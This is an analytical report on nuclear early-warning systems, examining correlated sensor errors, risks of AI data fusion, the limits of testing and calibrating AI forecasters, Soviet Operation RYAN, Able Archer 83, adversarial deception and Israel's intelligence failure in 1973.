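Dual phenomenology requires heat-sensing satellites and radars to agree before a warning is confirmed. A fault in a satellite's infrared detector doesn't affect the radars, and a falling rocket body that confuses a radar has no burning motor for the satellites to detect.

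Write h₁ and h₂ for the hit rates of the two sensors and f₁ and f₂ for their false-alarm rates. If their errors are independent, the probability that both raise an alarm is h₁ × h₂ on a day with an attack and f₁ × f₂ on a day without one. The likelihood ratio of a double alarm is therefore

(h₁ × h₂)/(f₁ × f₂) = (h₁/f₁) × (h₂/f₂)

which is the two separate likelihood ratios multiplied together. Two sensors that each give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 would both do so on 1 day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years.

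If 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other sensor, the chance of both giving a false alarm on the same day is about 5 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. That is about once in 54 years, roughly 50 times as often as with independent errors, even though each sensor is as accurate as before. The table is for an ordinary day and sensors that each catch 99 percent of attacks.

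| Share of false alarms with a common cause | How often both sensors are wrong together | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 day in 91,000 | 47% |
| 5% | 1 day in 20,000 | 16% |
| 20% | 1 day in 5,000 | 5% |
| All | 1 day in 1,000 | 1% |

Adding a third sensor hardly helps if the common cause affects it too. If all three sensors share 5 percent of their false alarms, they would still all give a false alarm together on about 1 day in 20,000, and an alarm from all three would be real only about 16 percent of the time. Reducing the shared portion from 5 percent to 1 percent would help far more than adding another radar.

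Nobody has published the real percentage. The history gives some reason for concern, since two of the four threat assessment conferences came from NORAD's central computers, which handled data from all the sensors. Warning systems can also share more ordinary things, such as electrical power. GAO complained in 1981 that NORAD's computers still lacked an independent power supply.

Requiring both sensors to agree also has drawbacks. It would lower the hit rate from 99 to 98 percent and delay confirmation by several minutes, because the radars detect missiles later than the satellites do. An attacker might also destroy one of the sensors first. Barrett and colleagues allow for the possibility that in a crisis leaders would accept a warning from one kind of sensor, and would treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Treating a lost sensor this way would make it harder for an attacker to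 prevent a warning, but it would also make false alarms more likely. If each sensor is out of service on 1 day in 100, one sensor's outage will coincide with the other's false alarm on about 1 day in 50,000, which is 20 times as often as two independent false alarms coincide.

### What fusion does to agreement

AI fusion could have helped in both American incidents. A program that compared the displays with the sensors would have immediately detected that the displays showed 200 missiles when the sensors showed none. It could also have flagged that the command posts were receiving different numbers. Software can learn how a working sensor behaves and flag one that starts to drift, and it can combine two signals that would each be too weak to set off an alarm.

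In principle, a perfect fusion model would do at least as well as any rule based on separate alarms, because it can weigh all the sensors' data in any way. But building one requires knowing how the sensors' errors occur together, and no training set contains many examples of the rarest combinations, which matter most.

The value of agreement between sensors depends on where their data are merged. In one design, separate software assesses each sensor's data and a final step compares the results. In another, a single model takes in all the data and produces one assessment. If the single model has wrongly learned that some pattern of exercises means war, that error will affect how it interprets both the satellite data and the radar data. An officer may then see a report that both sources are consistent with an attack, when the agreement results from one model's error.

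Suppose such a model gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, a tenth the rate of either sensor in the table, and catches 99 percent of attacks. An alarm from it on an ordinary day would be real about 9 percent of the time. If the two cruder sensors had independent errors, an alarm from both would be real 91 percent of the time. The model's alarm would be more likely to be real than the pair's only if more than about a tenth of the sensors' false alarms had a common cause.

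Fusion software also sits between the sensors and the commanders, where the faults of 1979 and 1980 occurred. Officers caught those faults because they could check the sensor data another way. A command post that received only the software's merged output could not make that check.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US general who has worked on military AI, is concerned about systems further from the warning chain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he argues that errors could spread through connected intelligence and planning systems, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were reading. For example, if a language model mistranslates an intercepted order and three offices use the translation, their reports will agree because they share the same error.

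### What China appears to be doing

China is building the sensors for dual phenomenology, but outsiders don't know whether it requires both types of sensor to confirm an attack before it retaliates. Richter and Tom conclude in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, that it probably doesn't. They cite the Pentagon's assessment that China has large warning radars and infrared satellites, which would let it fire back before an attacker's warheads explode.

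Richter and Tom infer their conclusion from what Chinese military writers discuss. A 2020 military textbook stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. Several studies by researchers with military affiliations use machine learning to combine data from different sensors into a single identification of a missile. Richter and Tom argue that this can make it hard to trace a detection back to the sensor that made it, and that operators short of time may accept the combined identification.

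However, Chinese military researchers have published studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. A 2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system, and Xi Jinping has affirmed that humans should control nuclear decisions.

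The weak point in their argument is that it relies on the absence of any public mention of a Chinese rule for when to believe a nuclear warning. Governments tend to keep such rules secret. Suppose someone thinks China is equally likely to have or lack the rule, and that there is a 20 percent chance that public writings would mention it if it existed. Finding no mention should lower the estimated probability that the rule exists only from 50 to 44 percent. The research papers are better evidence of what Chinese engineers would like to build, but they don't establish what the armed forces have deployed.

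Richter and Tom acknowledge that a confident judgment is difficult. They say they would change their minds if they saw, for example, evidence that each type of sensor has its own software ("dual algorithms") or that merged data serves only as advice.

They also identify a limit of dual phenomenology that applies to any country. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and don't follow a predictable arc, so a satellite may not be able to confirm what radar detects. They think China wants to detect these weapons mainly to shoot them down, not to trigger nuclear retaliation.

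### Keeping the sources separate

One safeguard is a provenance record, which accompanies each piece of data and lists the sensor it came from, the time, and every program that has altered it. The Pentagon's planned fusion tool is supposed to display the origin of its data. After June 1980, NORAD added similar software that traced each outgoing message back to its inputs. A "simulation" label that no later program could remove would probably have prevented the alarm of November 1979.

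However, a provenance record can mislead if its first entry is wrong. In March 1980 the radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one, so an accurate record of every later step would have traced the false report to a genuine radar. A record can also list a satellite and a radar as inputs without showing that the model's output depended almost entirely on the satellite. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in written intelligence assessments that support nuclear planning. That would at least help readers notice that three reports relied on one translation.

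Separately built models would offer stronger protection. One team could build software for the satellites and another for the radars, and officers could see both results before any combined score. NORAD had a version of this in 1980, when it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. But separate models may miss an attack that is faint on both sensors, which a combined model might catch. A government could run all three models and treat an alarm from the combined one as a reason to investigate further rather than as confirmation.

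Two models from different teams can still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same simulated attacks or built from the same commercial model. These shared errors can be measured in peacetime, because false alarms occur without an attack. At the Space Force's rate of about 6,500 potential missile events a month, two models that each wrongly flag 1 harmless event in 1,000 should both flag the same one about once in 13 years if their errors are independent. If 5 percent of their errors have a common cause, this should happen about four times a year, so a year or two of records would be enough to distinguish the two cases. This test would work for telling missiles from clutter, but it would be much less informative about telling an attack from an exercise, where there are fewer cases and a crisis may cause shared errors that don't occur in quiet years.

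Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the command that decides whether an attack is happening separate from the command that would respond to it. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, but everyone they asked agreed. If both commands now relied on the same AI model, keeping them separate would do little to make their judgments independent.

### Fail-safe reviews

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative urges every nuclear-armed state to examine its systems for such weaknesses. Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic checks of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The organization argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as intended and that engineers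 can test them adequately. It also argues that promising to keep a human in the loop is not enough if that human depends on AI's assessments.

A useful review would trace every path from the sensors to the president and mark each computer, model, data set and power line that more than one path relies on. Working on a copy of the system, reviewers could then feed a false attack into each shared point and see whether anyone could tell it was false. After 1979 the United States spent $16 million on a separate test center so that engineers could test software without touching the live system.

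Reviews have limits, though. Software may change soon after a review, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the reviewers' work. Shanahan doubts that any current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Experts also miss problems. Brown's staff had investigated the 1979 alarm before test data entered the system again, and a team had visited NORAD the day before the chip produced false numbers again on June 6.

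Governments may also fail to act on what reviewers find. GAO had been reporting problems with NORAD's computers since 1978, including the need for a dependable power supply. In September 1985, the central command center still did not have one.

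## Training and testing AI for an attack that has not happened

Machine-learning software learns from examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. This matters less for detecting missiles, because a burning rocket motor looks much the same whoever launches it, so software can learn from tests, space launches and regional wars. Learning to recognize that a state is preparing to attack is much harder, because developers have to use substitutes for real preparations and can't check how good those substitutes are.

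### Substitutes for a real attack

Test launches show what a missile looks like, but usually only one at a time. Regional wars add data on salvos of shorter-range weapons. Neither shows hundreds of long-range missiles rising together while the attacker jams radios and blinds satellites, so even a good launch detector would be operating in new conditions in a nuclear war.

The closest real examples of preparations for a strategic attack come from the weeks before conventional invasions, when armies move troops, fuel and field hospitals. Such invasions are few, and a state planning a surprise nuclear strike might do none of those things. Military exercises are plentiful, but they are examples only of activity that is not an attack. Developers can simulate any number of attacks, but each simulation includes only what they expect an attacker to do. McDonnell and colleagues point out that wars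 and crises are rare and mostly unlike one another, so most training data will come from peacetime rivalry.

If every example of peace is a real recording and every example of attack comes from a simulator, software can get a perfect score by learning to recognize simulated data, perhaps because the simulated sensors never drop out. It might then miss a real attack but sound the alarm if test data reached the live system, as test data did at NORAD in 1979. Developers can reduce this risk by inserting simulated attacks into real recordings and by simulating quiet days.

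The way developers score a model during training also affects its warnings. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), a study of forecasting war deaths, explains that a model trained to minimize its error is unlikely to predict the start of a new conflict, because correctly predicting such a rare event improves its score too little to justify the risk of being wrong. It suggests a separate score that heavily rewards predicting outbreaks. Developers using such a score would be deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before any official sees the software.

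### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which software was trained and those in which people use it. A crisis causes a large shift. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a massive cyberattack, which in peacetime might be grave enough to warrant a nuclear response. In a war that has already killed thousands, using a cyberattack instead of a missile strike could be a step toward de-escalation. Software trained on peacetime data might not distinguish between the two cases.

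More capable models don't necessarily make better forecasts when a trend reverses. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 language models on forecasting series of numbers that grew faster and faster and then turned down. On simulated epidemics, models with higher scores on general benchmarks made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62. On series that grew steadily before a similar fall, the more capable models did better (+0.61). The capable models had detected the accelerating trend and extended it, so their highest estimates were far above the actual values. When forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

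Mobilizations can also speed up and then stop when leaders reach a deal. Nobody seems to have tested whether models overestimate them in the same way, and the overestimation appeared with old measles records but not with influenza. Most forecasting benchmarks might miss it because they use yes-or-no questions. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into probabilities for such questions, the more capable models looked better.

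### How well current models forecast conflict

The clearest false-alarm figures come from forecasts of escalation in existing conflicts. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested forecasts of whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30 percent. This happened in one in five of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries. Two language models received only the country's name and the dates, while a simple statistical formula received 11 measures of recent violence but not the country's name.

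Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave one of those models, Llama 3.3, detailed evidence on 310 cases in five countries. The model answered at once in one version, while in another it first identified what kind of uncertainty it faced, such as conflicting sources, and then took a matching step, such as comparing those sources. The rates below follow from the two papers' results.

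| Forecaster | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a warning was right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, country and dates only | 83% | 66% | 24% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 52% | 39% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Statistical formula | 59% | 34% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 with evidence, answering at once | 38% | 37% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 with evidence, matching steps to doubts | 68% | 50% | 26% | 1.3 |

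None of these warnings carries much information. Even a warning with the best likelihood ratio, 1.8, would raise the chance of attack on an ordinary day only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 57,000. The language models' predictions also seem to have depended more on the country than on events there. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries with little English-language news coverage. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries and missed all five escalations there. When Nemkova added recent counts of violent events, both models' forecasts got worse overall.

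Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are generally better forecasters. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026. With access to earlier news, the leading models roughly matched a prediction market on the 54 questions where comparison was possible. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models on average did worse than they would have by always answering 50 percent. Searching for news improved most kinds of forecast but helped little or not at all in geopolitics, perhaps because the coverage was largely commentary and rival predictions.

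The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran provided a test closer to attack warning. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave several models the news published up to February 27, the day before the first strikes. The models' answers generally treated the American build-up as a sign of coming war, but differed on how much weight to give reports of progress at talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash weighted those reports heavily and interpreted the build-up largely as leverage, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was that the build-up had gone too far for diplomacy alone.

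Claude's reading of this crisis was better, but that doesn't show it is the better warning system. Li and colleagues studied only one crisis, which ended in war, so a model that expected war after every build-up would also have been right. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require giving the same models the news from many crises that ended peacefully. This build-up was also in the newspapers for weeks, while a state planning a surprise nuclear attack would try to hide its preparations.

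### Probabilities that nobody can check

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 90 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Researchers check this by grouping similar forecasts and comparing each group's average probability with how often the events happened. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

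An error of 6 percentage points would be serious for a government that raises readiness when the chance of attack passes 0.1 percent. The average gap is also almost useless for judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose a model puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100,000 on crisis days when it is really 1 in 1,000. This hundredfold error would produce a gap of only about 0.1 percentage points. Showing that the true chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crisis days without an attack, or a hundred crises of 30 days each.

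Overconfident alarms are easier to expose. If a system is well calibrated, two separate 90 percent warnings should both be wrong only 1 percent of the time, so two such failures would be good reason to distrust its scores, though one would prove little. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) argues that a place may have been in real danger even if the forecast violence did not occur, as in northeastern Nigeria after the militant group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which serious violence occurred in part of Cameroon although more than 99 percent of the model's simulated outcomes had none. Either forecast could have been reasonable. Researchers can judge such models over thousands of places and months, but there is no comparable set of cases for nuclear attack.

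Test results also depend on how long testers wait for the predicted event. Li and colleagues counted an event as not having happened if it had not occurred by the time they wrote, at least a week after the forecast, and they warn that it could still happen later. A test that waited only a week would count a correct warning of an attack a month away as a false alarm.

Developers can correct one calibration error by calculation. Because attacks are so rare, they may train software on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days. If the software then reports a 99 percent chance of attack, that figure is correct only if attacks occur on half of all days. The evidence behind it is 99 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a quiet day, a likelihood ratio of 99. If attacks occur on about one day in 100,000, the real probability is about 0.1 percent. The correction requires an assumed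 base rate, and it works only if real attacks look like the simulated ones.

### Three thousand quiet days

False alarms are easier to measure than hits because every quiet day is a test. If a system gives a false alarm on a share f of days, and the days are independent, the chance of n quiet days in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below f, testers need enough quiet days to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

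n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f), or roughly 3/f

| To show that false alarms occur on fewer than | Alarm-free days needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 299,572 | 820 years |

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an alarm on an ordinary day would be more likely real than false only if it came from a system in the bottom row. Even a system with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate allowed in the second row, would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 days without a false alarm. After one false alarm, testers would need about 4,700 days in total.

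If developers retrain a model every year, they can collect at most 365 days of evidence on each version, enough to show only that false alarms occur on fewer than about 0.8 percent of days. Running a new version on 20 years of recordings would help, if the developers had not trained it on them. But old recordings come from old sensors, and most of the days were calm, so testers would learn little about how often the system gives false alarms in a crisis, when they matter most.

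Missile detection doesn't have this problem. At about 6,500 potential missile events a month, the Space Force collects 3,000 of them in two weeks.

Testers can estimate the hit rate for a nuclear attack only from simulations. If software detects all of 299 simulated attacks, they can be 95 percent confident that it would detect more than 99 percent of attacks drawn from the same simulator. Running more simulations would narrow that estimate but would not show whether a real attack would resemble the simulated ones. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that it would, and that the software would catch 99 percent of attacks that resemble the simulations but only 20 percent of those that don't. Its expected hit rate is then about 75 percent. If the chance of attack on a crisis day is 1 in 1,000 and the system gives no warning, that chance should fall only to about 1 in 4,000. With a true hit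 rate of 99 percent, it would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

### RYAN and its indicators

The Soviet Union built a strategic warning system on indicators that nobody could test against an attack. In 1981, the KGB, the Soviet security service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. The effort was called Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, describes instructions sent to London in 1983 for officers to check blood bank stocks, look for possible shelters, and watch the people who would make nuclear decisions and the heads of churches and banks. The KGB created 300 posts for the work.

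The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is 40 pages long. Strategic Study India (2014), which reposted historians' introduction to the files, gives the number of indicators as 292, including one about the White House parking lot. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* cites a US presidential advisory board on a Soviet computer program, created in 1979, that combined military, political and economic indicators to assess the risk of a first strike.

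An indicator is useful only if it is more common before an attack than in peacetime. Soviet planners could imagine what the West would do before a strike, but they also needed to know how often it did the same things for other reasons. Suppose 80 percent of attack preparations would include building up blood stocks. If blood banks do that in 5 percent of ordinary months, the indicator has a likelihood ratio of 16. If they do it in half of ordinary months, the ratio is 1.6, and the buildup is very weak evidence of a coming attack.

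A long list of indicators makes false alarms more likely. If each of 292 indicators appeared by chance in just 1 percent of peaceful months, about 95 percent of monthly reports would include at least one, and the average report would include about three. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986) mentioned an increase in consultations among NATO governments after the US-Soviet summit in Reykjavik, which could be expected whether or not they were planning a war.

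In August 1984, according to Unredacted, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise. Wolf wrote that officials had to keep assessing whether a development was really a crisis. But the next month, according to the History News Network, the head of the KGB repeated in a secret letter that the most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". An officer who read that letter had good reason to keep a low threshold for reporting.

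The KGB did not know how often its warning indicators appeared when no attack was coming, but its own monthly reports were collecting that data. The reports continued until April 1989, and no attack came during that time. Analysts could have counted how often each indicator appeared and given almost no weight to the common ones. This would have reduced false alarms, although it could not have shown which indicators would precede a real attack.

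### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to Unredacted, it had several unusual features that year: 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence, commanders moved to an alternate war headquarters, and participants sometimes mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes". Several of these matched indicators on the Soviet list, and RYAN reportedly produced warnings that the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

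Those who consider the episode dangerous have some good evidence. The National Security Archive (2018) published documents showing that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Days after the exercise, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that it was hard to tell a NATO exercise from an attack. He may have been trying to sway public opinion, since the Soviet Union was then campaigning against new American missiles in Europe. But a Soviet military journal, whose readers needed less persuading, made the same point in February 1984.

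The case for doubt rests mainly on gaps in the record. Much of the story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, and few other Soviet sources exist. The East German files on RYAN do not discuss Able Archer 83, according to Strategic Study India, and the topic did not come up in the August 1984 meeting. If the KGB had believed in November that war was days away, one might expect its closest partner to have heard about it. But intelligence services don't always tell their partners about their mistakes.

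The documents are stronger evidence of a general fear of war in 1983 than of Soviet leaders mistaking this exercise for an attack. A CIA journal article, quoted by the National Security Archive, described Soviet fears of a first strike as exaggerated but "scarcely insane". It is still unclear how close those fears came to causing military action.

The indicators would have been unreliable even if everyone in Moscow had stayed calm. Suppose commanders would move to an alternate headquarters in 95 percent of attack preparations and in 2 percent of ordinary weeks. The likelihood ratio for attack preparations over an ordinary week is then about 48. But if commanders also make the move in 90 percent of exercises of this kind, the ratio for attack preparations over an exercise is only about 1.06. Soviet analysts needed to look for steps that an attacker would take and an exercise would leave out.

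### Simulations, anomalies and "unknown"

Simulations can reveal that a warning system would miss an attack, but passing them doesn't prove that it would detect a real one, because developers can only test situations they have thought of. Merrill and colleagues tested AI models' forecasts using a computer strategy game in which AI players build rival empires. They froze each game, described the situation to the models, and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Because each game was new, no model could have memorized the outcome. A similar test for warning systems could include attacks disguised as exercises and crises that end in a deal.

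Anomaly detection avoids the shortage of attack data by learning only what is normal and flagging whatever differs from it. Peacetime data for this are abundant. But unusual activity is not always hostile, and a system trained on earlier exercises might well have flagged the radio-silent airlift in 1983, which was also part of an exercise. Such a system could also miss an attacker who prepared so slowly that it learned to treat the preparations as normal.

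Software could also report "unknown" when its data don't support an answer. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that language models' forecasts suffered more when the models confidently misremembered related facts than when they lacked them. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. Disagreement among them would be a good reason to report "unknown".

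Software that can abstain looks more accurate on the questions it does answer, but it is likely to abstain during an attack because an attack is unfamiliar. Suppose it reports "unknown" on 1 percent of quiet days and on 60 percent of days with an attack. An "unknown" then has a likelihood ratio of 60, which raises the chance of attack on an ordinary day from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,700. On a crisis day, it would raise the chance from 0.1 percent to about 6 percent. If crises confuse the software so much that it abstains on 30 percent of crisis days without an attack, the chance rises only to 0.2 percent. Testers should therefore count abstentions separately instead of leaving them out of the results.

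A warning center also needs to decide in advance what its staff will do when the software reports "unknown". In Nemkova and Indukuri's experiment, having the model label its uncertainty made almost no difference unless each label led to a different action. That gain was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for Llama 3.3. If two sources conflict, staff can check the original data from each. If the situation is unlike anything in the training data, more of the same data won't help, and staff may need to consult people who know the country.

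## Deception by an adversary who knows the warning system

A state that plans an attack can learn what the other side's warning system looks for. It can then hide those signs, or produce them when it has no attack planned. Error rates measured in quiet periods may not hold against such an opponent, and even the base rate of attack depends on how the defender has set the system.

### Four aims of deception

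A deceiver might want to do any of four things:

- **Hide a real attack.** The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home.
- **Cause a false alarm**, perhaps to see how the defender responds.
- **Cause repeated false alarms**, so that the defender ignores the real one.
- **Set two other states against each other**, which is called third-party provocation. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers during the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

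The Stuxnet and Olympic cases come from *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), a mathematical study of how to deter attackers the victim may not be able to identify.

A defender who lowers the warning threshold to catch a hidden attack also makes it easier for an adversary to provoke false alarms. If the defender then raises the threshold after a run of provoked alarms, an attack becomes easier to hide.

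### Cheap and costly signals

Signals differ in how much harder a false version is to produce than a true one. A false announcement that troops are only exercising is almost as easy to make as a true one, but the heat of several hundred rocket motors is much harder to fake.

Suppose a burst of coded radio traffic comes before 90 percent of real attacks and on 1 percent of quiet days, a likelihood ratio of 90. If the adversary fakes the traffic on a random tenth of quiet days, it will appear on about 11 percent of them, and the ratio falls to about 8. If the adversary also keeps its radios silent before nine out of ten real attacks, the ratio falls to about 0.8, which makes the traffic very weak evidence against an attack. Software trained on older records would still treat it as strong evidence of one.

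If someone perfectly imitates an attack on a share q of the days without one, the evidence that the imitation reproduces can't have a likelihood ratio above 1/q, however good the sensors are. Suppose this happens on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Even a system that caught every attack and raised no other false alarms would then have a likelihood ratio of only 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day were 1 in 100,000, its alarm would be real about 9 percent of the time.

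*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies a game in which a sender knows a secret and sends a message about it. A detector sometimes catches lies, and a receiver decides what to believe. Fully honest signaling is never stable in this game. In some cases, senders with different secrets all send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it and must rely on the detector alone. *Deception by Design* (2015) notes that a stable outcome of this kind always exists if nobody can detect lies.

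The model fits attack warning imperfectly, because its sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, while a peaceful state usually wants others to believe it is peaceful. But the point about identical messages still applies. A state preparing an attack and a state holding an exercise will both say they are holding an exercise, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

### A threshold game

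Suppose an adversary would gain G from a surprise attack and lose L from an attack that the defender detected in time, and that not attacking is worth zero. If the warning system has a hit rate of h, attacking pays when

(1 − h) × G > h × L, or h < G/(G + L)

If detection would cost the adversary four times what surprise would gain, attacking pays only when the hit rate is below 20 percent.

If the owners of the earlier system with a d′ of 3 assume a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack and consider a miss as bad as a false alarm, they will choose a threshold so strict that it catches only 1 percent of attacks. If an adversary knew this, it would attack, and the assumed base rate would be wrong because the defender had relied on it.

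With the looser threshold, the system catches 49 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm every 2.3 years. The adversary no longer gains by attacking, so it doesn't attack, and every alarm is false. After 20 years, officials will have seen eight or nine false alarms and no attacks, and they may well conclude that the system is too sensitive. If they tighten the threshold enough, the adversary will again gain by attacking.

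The problem is sharper if the defender decides after each alarm whether to respond. Suppose a system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of quiet days, and the defender raises readiness when an attack is at least 0.1 percent likely. If attacks were so rare that an alarm was less likely than that to be real, the defender would stop responding and attacking would become worthwhile, while more frequent attacks would lead the defender to respond every time, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. The two sides reach equilibrium when an alarm is exactly 0.1 percent likely to be real, which implies a daily chance of attack of about 1 in 990,000. The defender then responds to about one alarm in five, chosen at random. No warning center would choose that way, but a habit of dismissing some alarms has the same effect.

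If engineers cut this system's false-alarm rate tenfold, the game's equilibrium shifts to about 1 attack in 9.9 million days. An alarm is still only 0.1 percent likely to be real, because attacks become rarer along with false alarms.

A defender could do better by committing to respond to every alarm, even though nearly all are false. Baliga and colleagues likewise find that commitment improves deterrence, although in their model the defender should not always promise to retaliate more. A government could reasonably commit to raising readiness after every alarm, but hardly to launching missiles.

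More information can even hurt a defender who has made no commitment. In the same model, deterrence may weaken if the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or seeks too much certainty about who is responsible. The second result may occur because a defender who expects proof stops responding to evidence that used to be enough.

All of this assumes that the defender knows what the adversary stands to gain. Israel thought it did in 1973.

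### Egypt's exercises and the war of October 1973

On the afternoon of October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. About 80 percent of Israel's army were reservists. The army's plans assumed at least two days' warning to call them up, but it got nine and a half hours.

The Egyptians had prepared their attack under cover of annual maneuvers that they announced well in advance. According to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, units moved up to the canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden behind a sand rampart. Two days before the attack, the government announced that it was demobilizing 20,000 troops. Brookings' *Enigma* reports that 95 percent of the prisoners Israel later questioned had learned of the war only on the morning of the attack, so eavesdropping on them earlier would have supported the cover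 story.

Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, describes another purpose of the earlier maneuvers, which was to make Israel go on alert periodically until it became used to such activity. On this view, Israel missed the real attack because it had been through too many false alarms.

Israeli records only partly support that. In December 1972 the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had already put the chance of an attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero", according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed a fixed belief, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The commission also found no grounds for Zeira's promise to give the army enough warning to mobilize.

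The false alarm that mattered most came in April, when a highly placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, warned Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, that war would come in mid-May. Military intelligence judged war very unlikely. The government called up some reservists anyway, at considerable expense, and no war came. When an intelligence officer briefed Prime Minister Golda Meir on October 3, he reminded her that his service had been right in May. The episode probably did more to raise the standing of the people who dismissed alarms than to make Israel tired of alarms.

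Some of the evidence was hard to explain as an exercise. Brookings reports that Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. On October 5 Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet personnel from Egypt and Syria. Zeira offered several innocent explanations, including a Soviet fear that Israel was about to attack, and called the likelihood of war "even lower than low", according to Ynetnews.

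Invented numbers show how much the starting belief mattered. Suppose Moscow would evacuate families before half of the wars it knew were coming, but in only one of every 1,000 ordinary weeks. The evacuation then has a likelihood ratio of 500. An official who had put the chance of war that week at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 5 percent, which is still a "low probability". One who had started at 1 in 50 should raise it to about 91 percent.

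The conception had once been well founded. It drew on Marwan's reports that President Anwar Sadat would wait for long-range bombers and missiles before going to war. Marwan later reported that Sadat had changed his mind, and the Soviet Union delivered the missiles in August, but Israel did not change its estimate. Zeira came to believe that Marwan was a double agent who had planted the idea. Brookings thinks he was genuine, as do most experts who have examined the evidence. Sadat wanted a limited war to break a diplomatic deadlock and could gain from one he didn't expect to win, so Israel had underestimated G in the game.

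US analysts did no better. A memo in the CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War* (1973) records that they saw Egypt's activities in late September as "essentially carbon copies" of earlier exercises. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, later recalled that Washington had assumed the Israelis knew best, so US agreement with Israel's assessment was weak confirmation of it.

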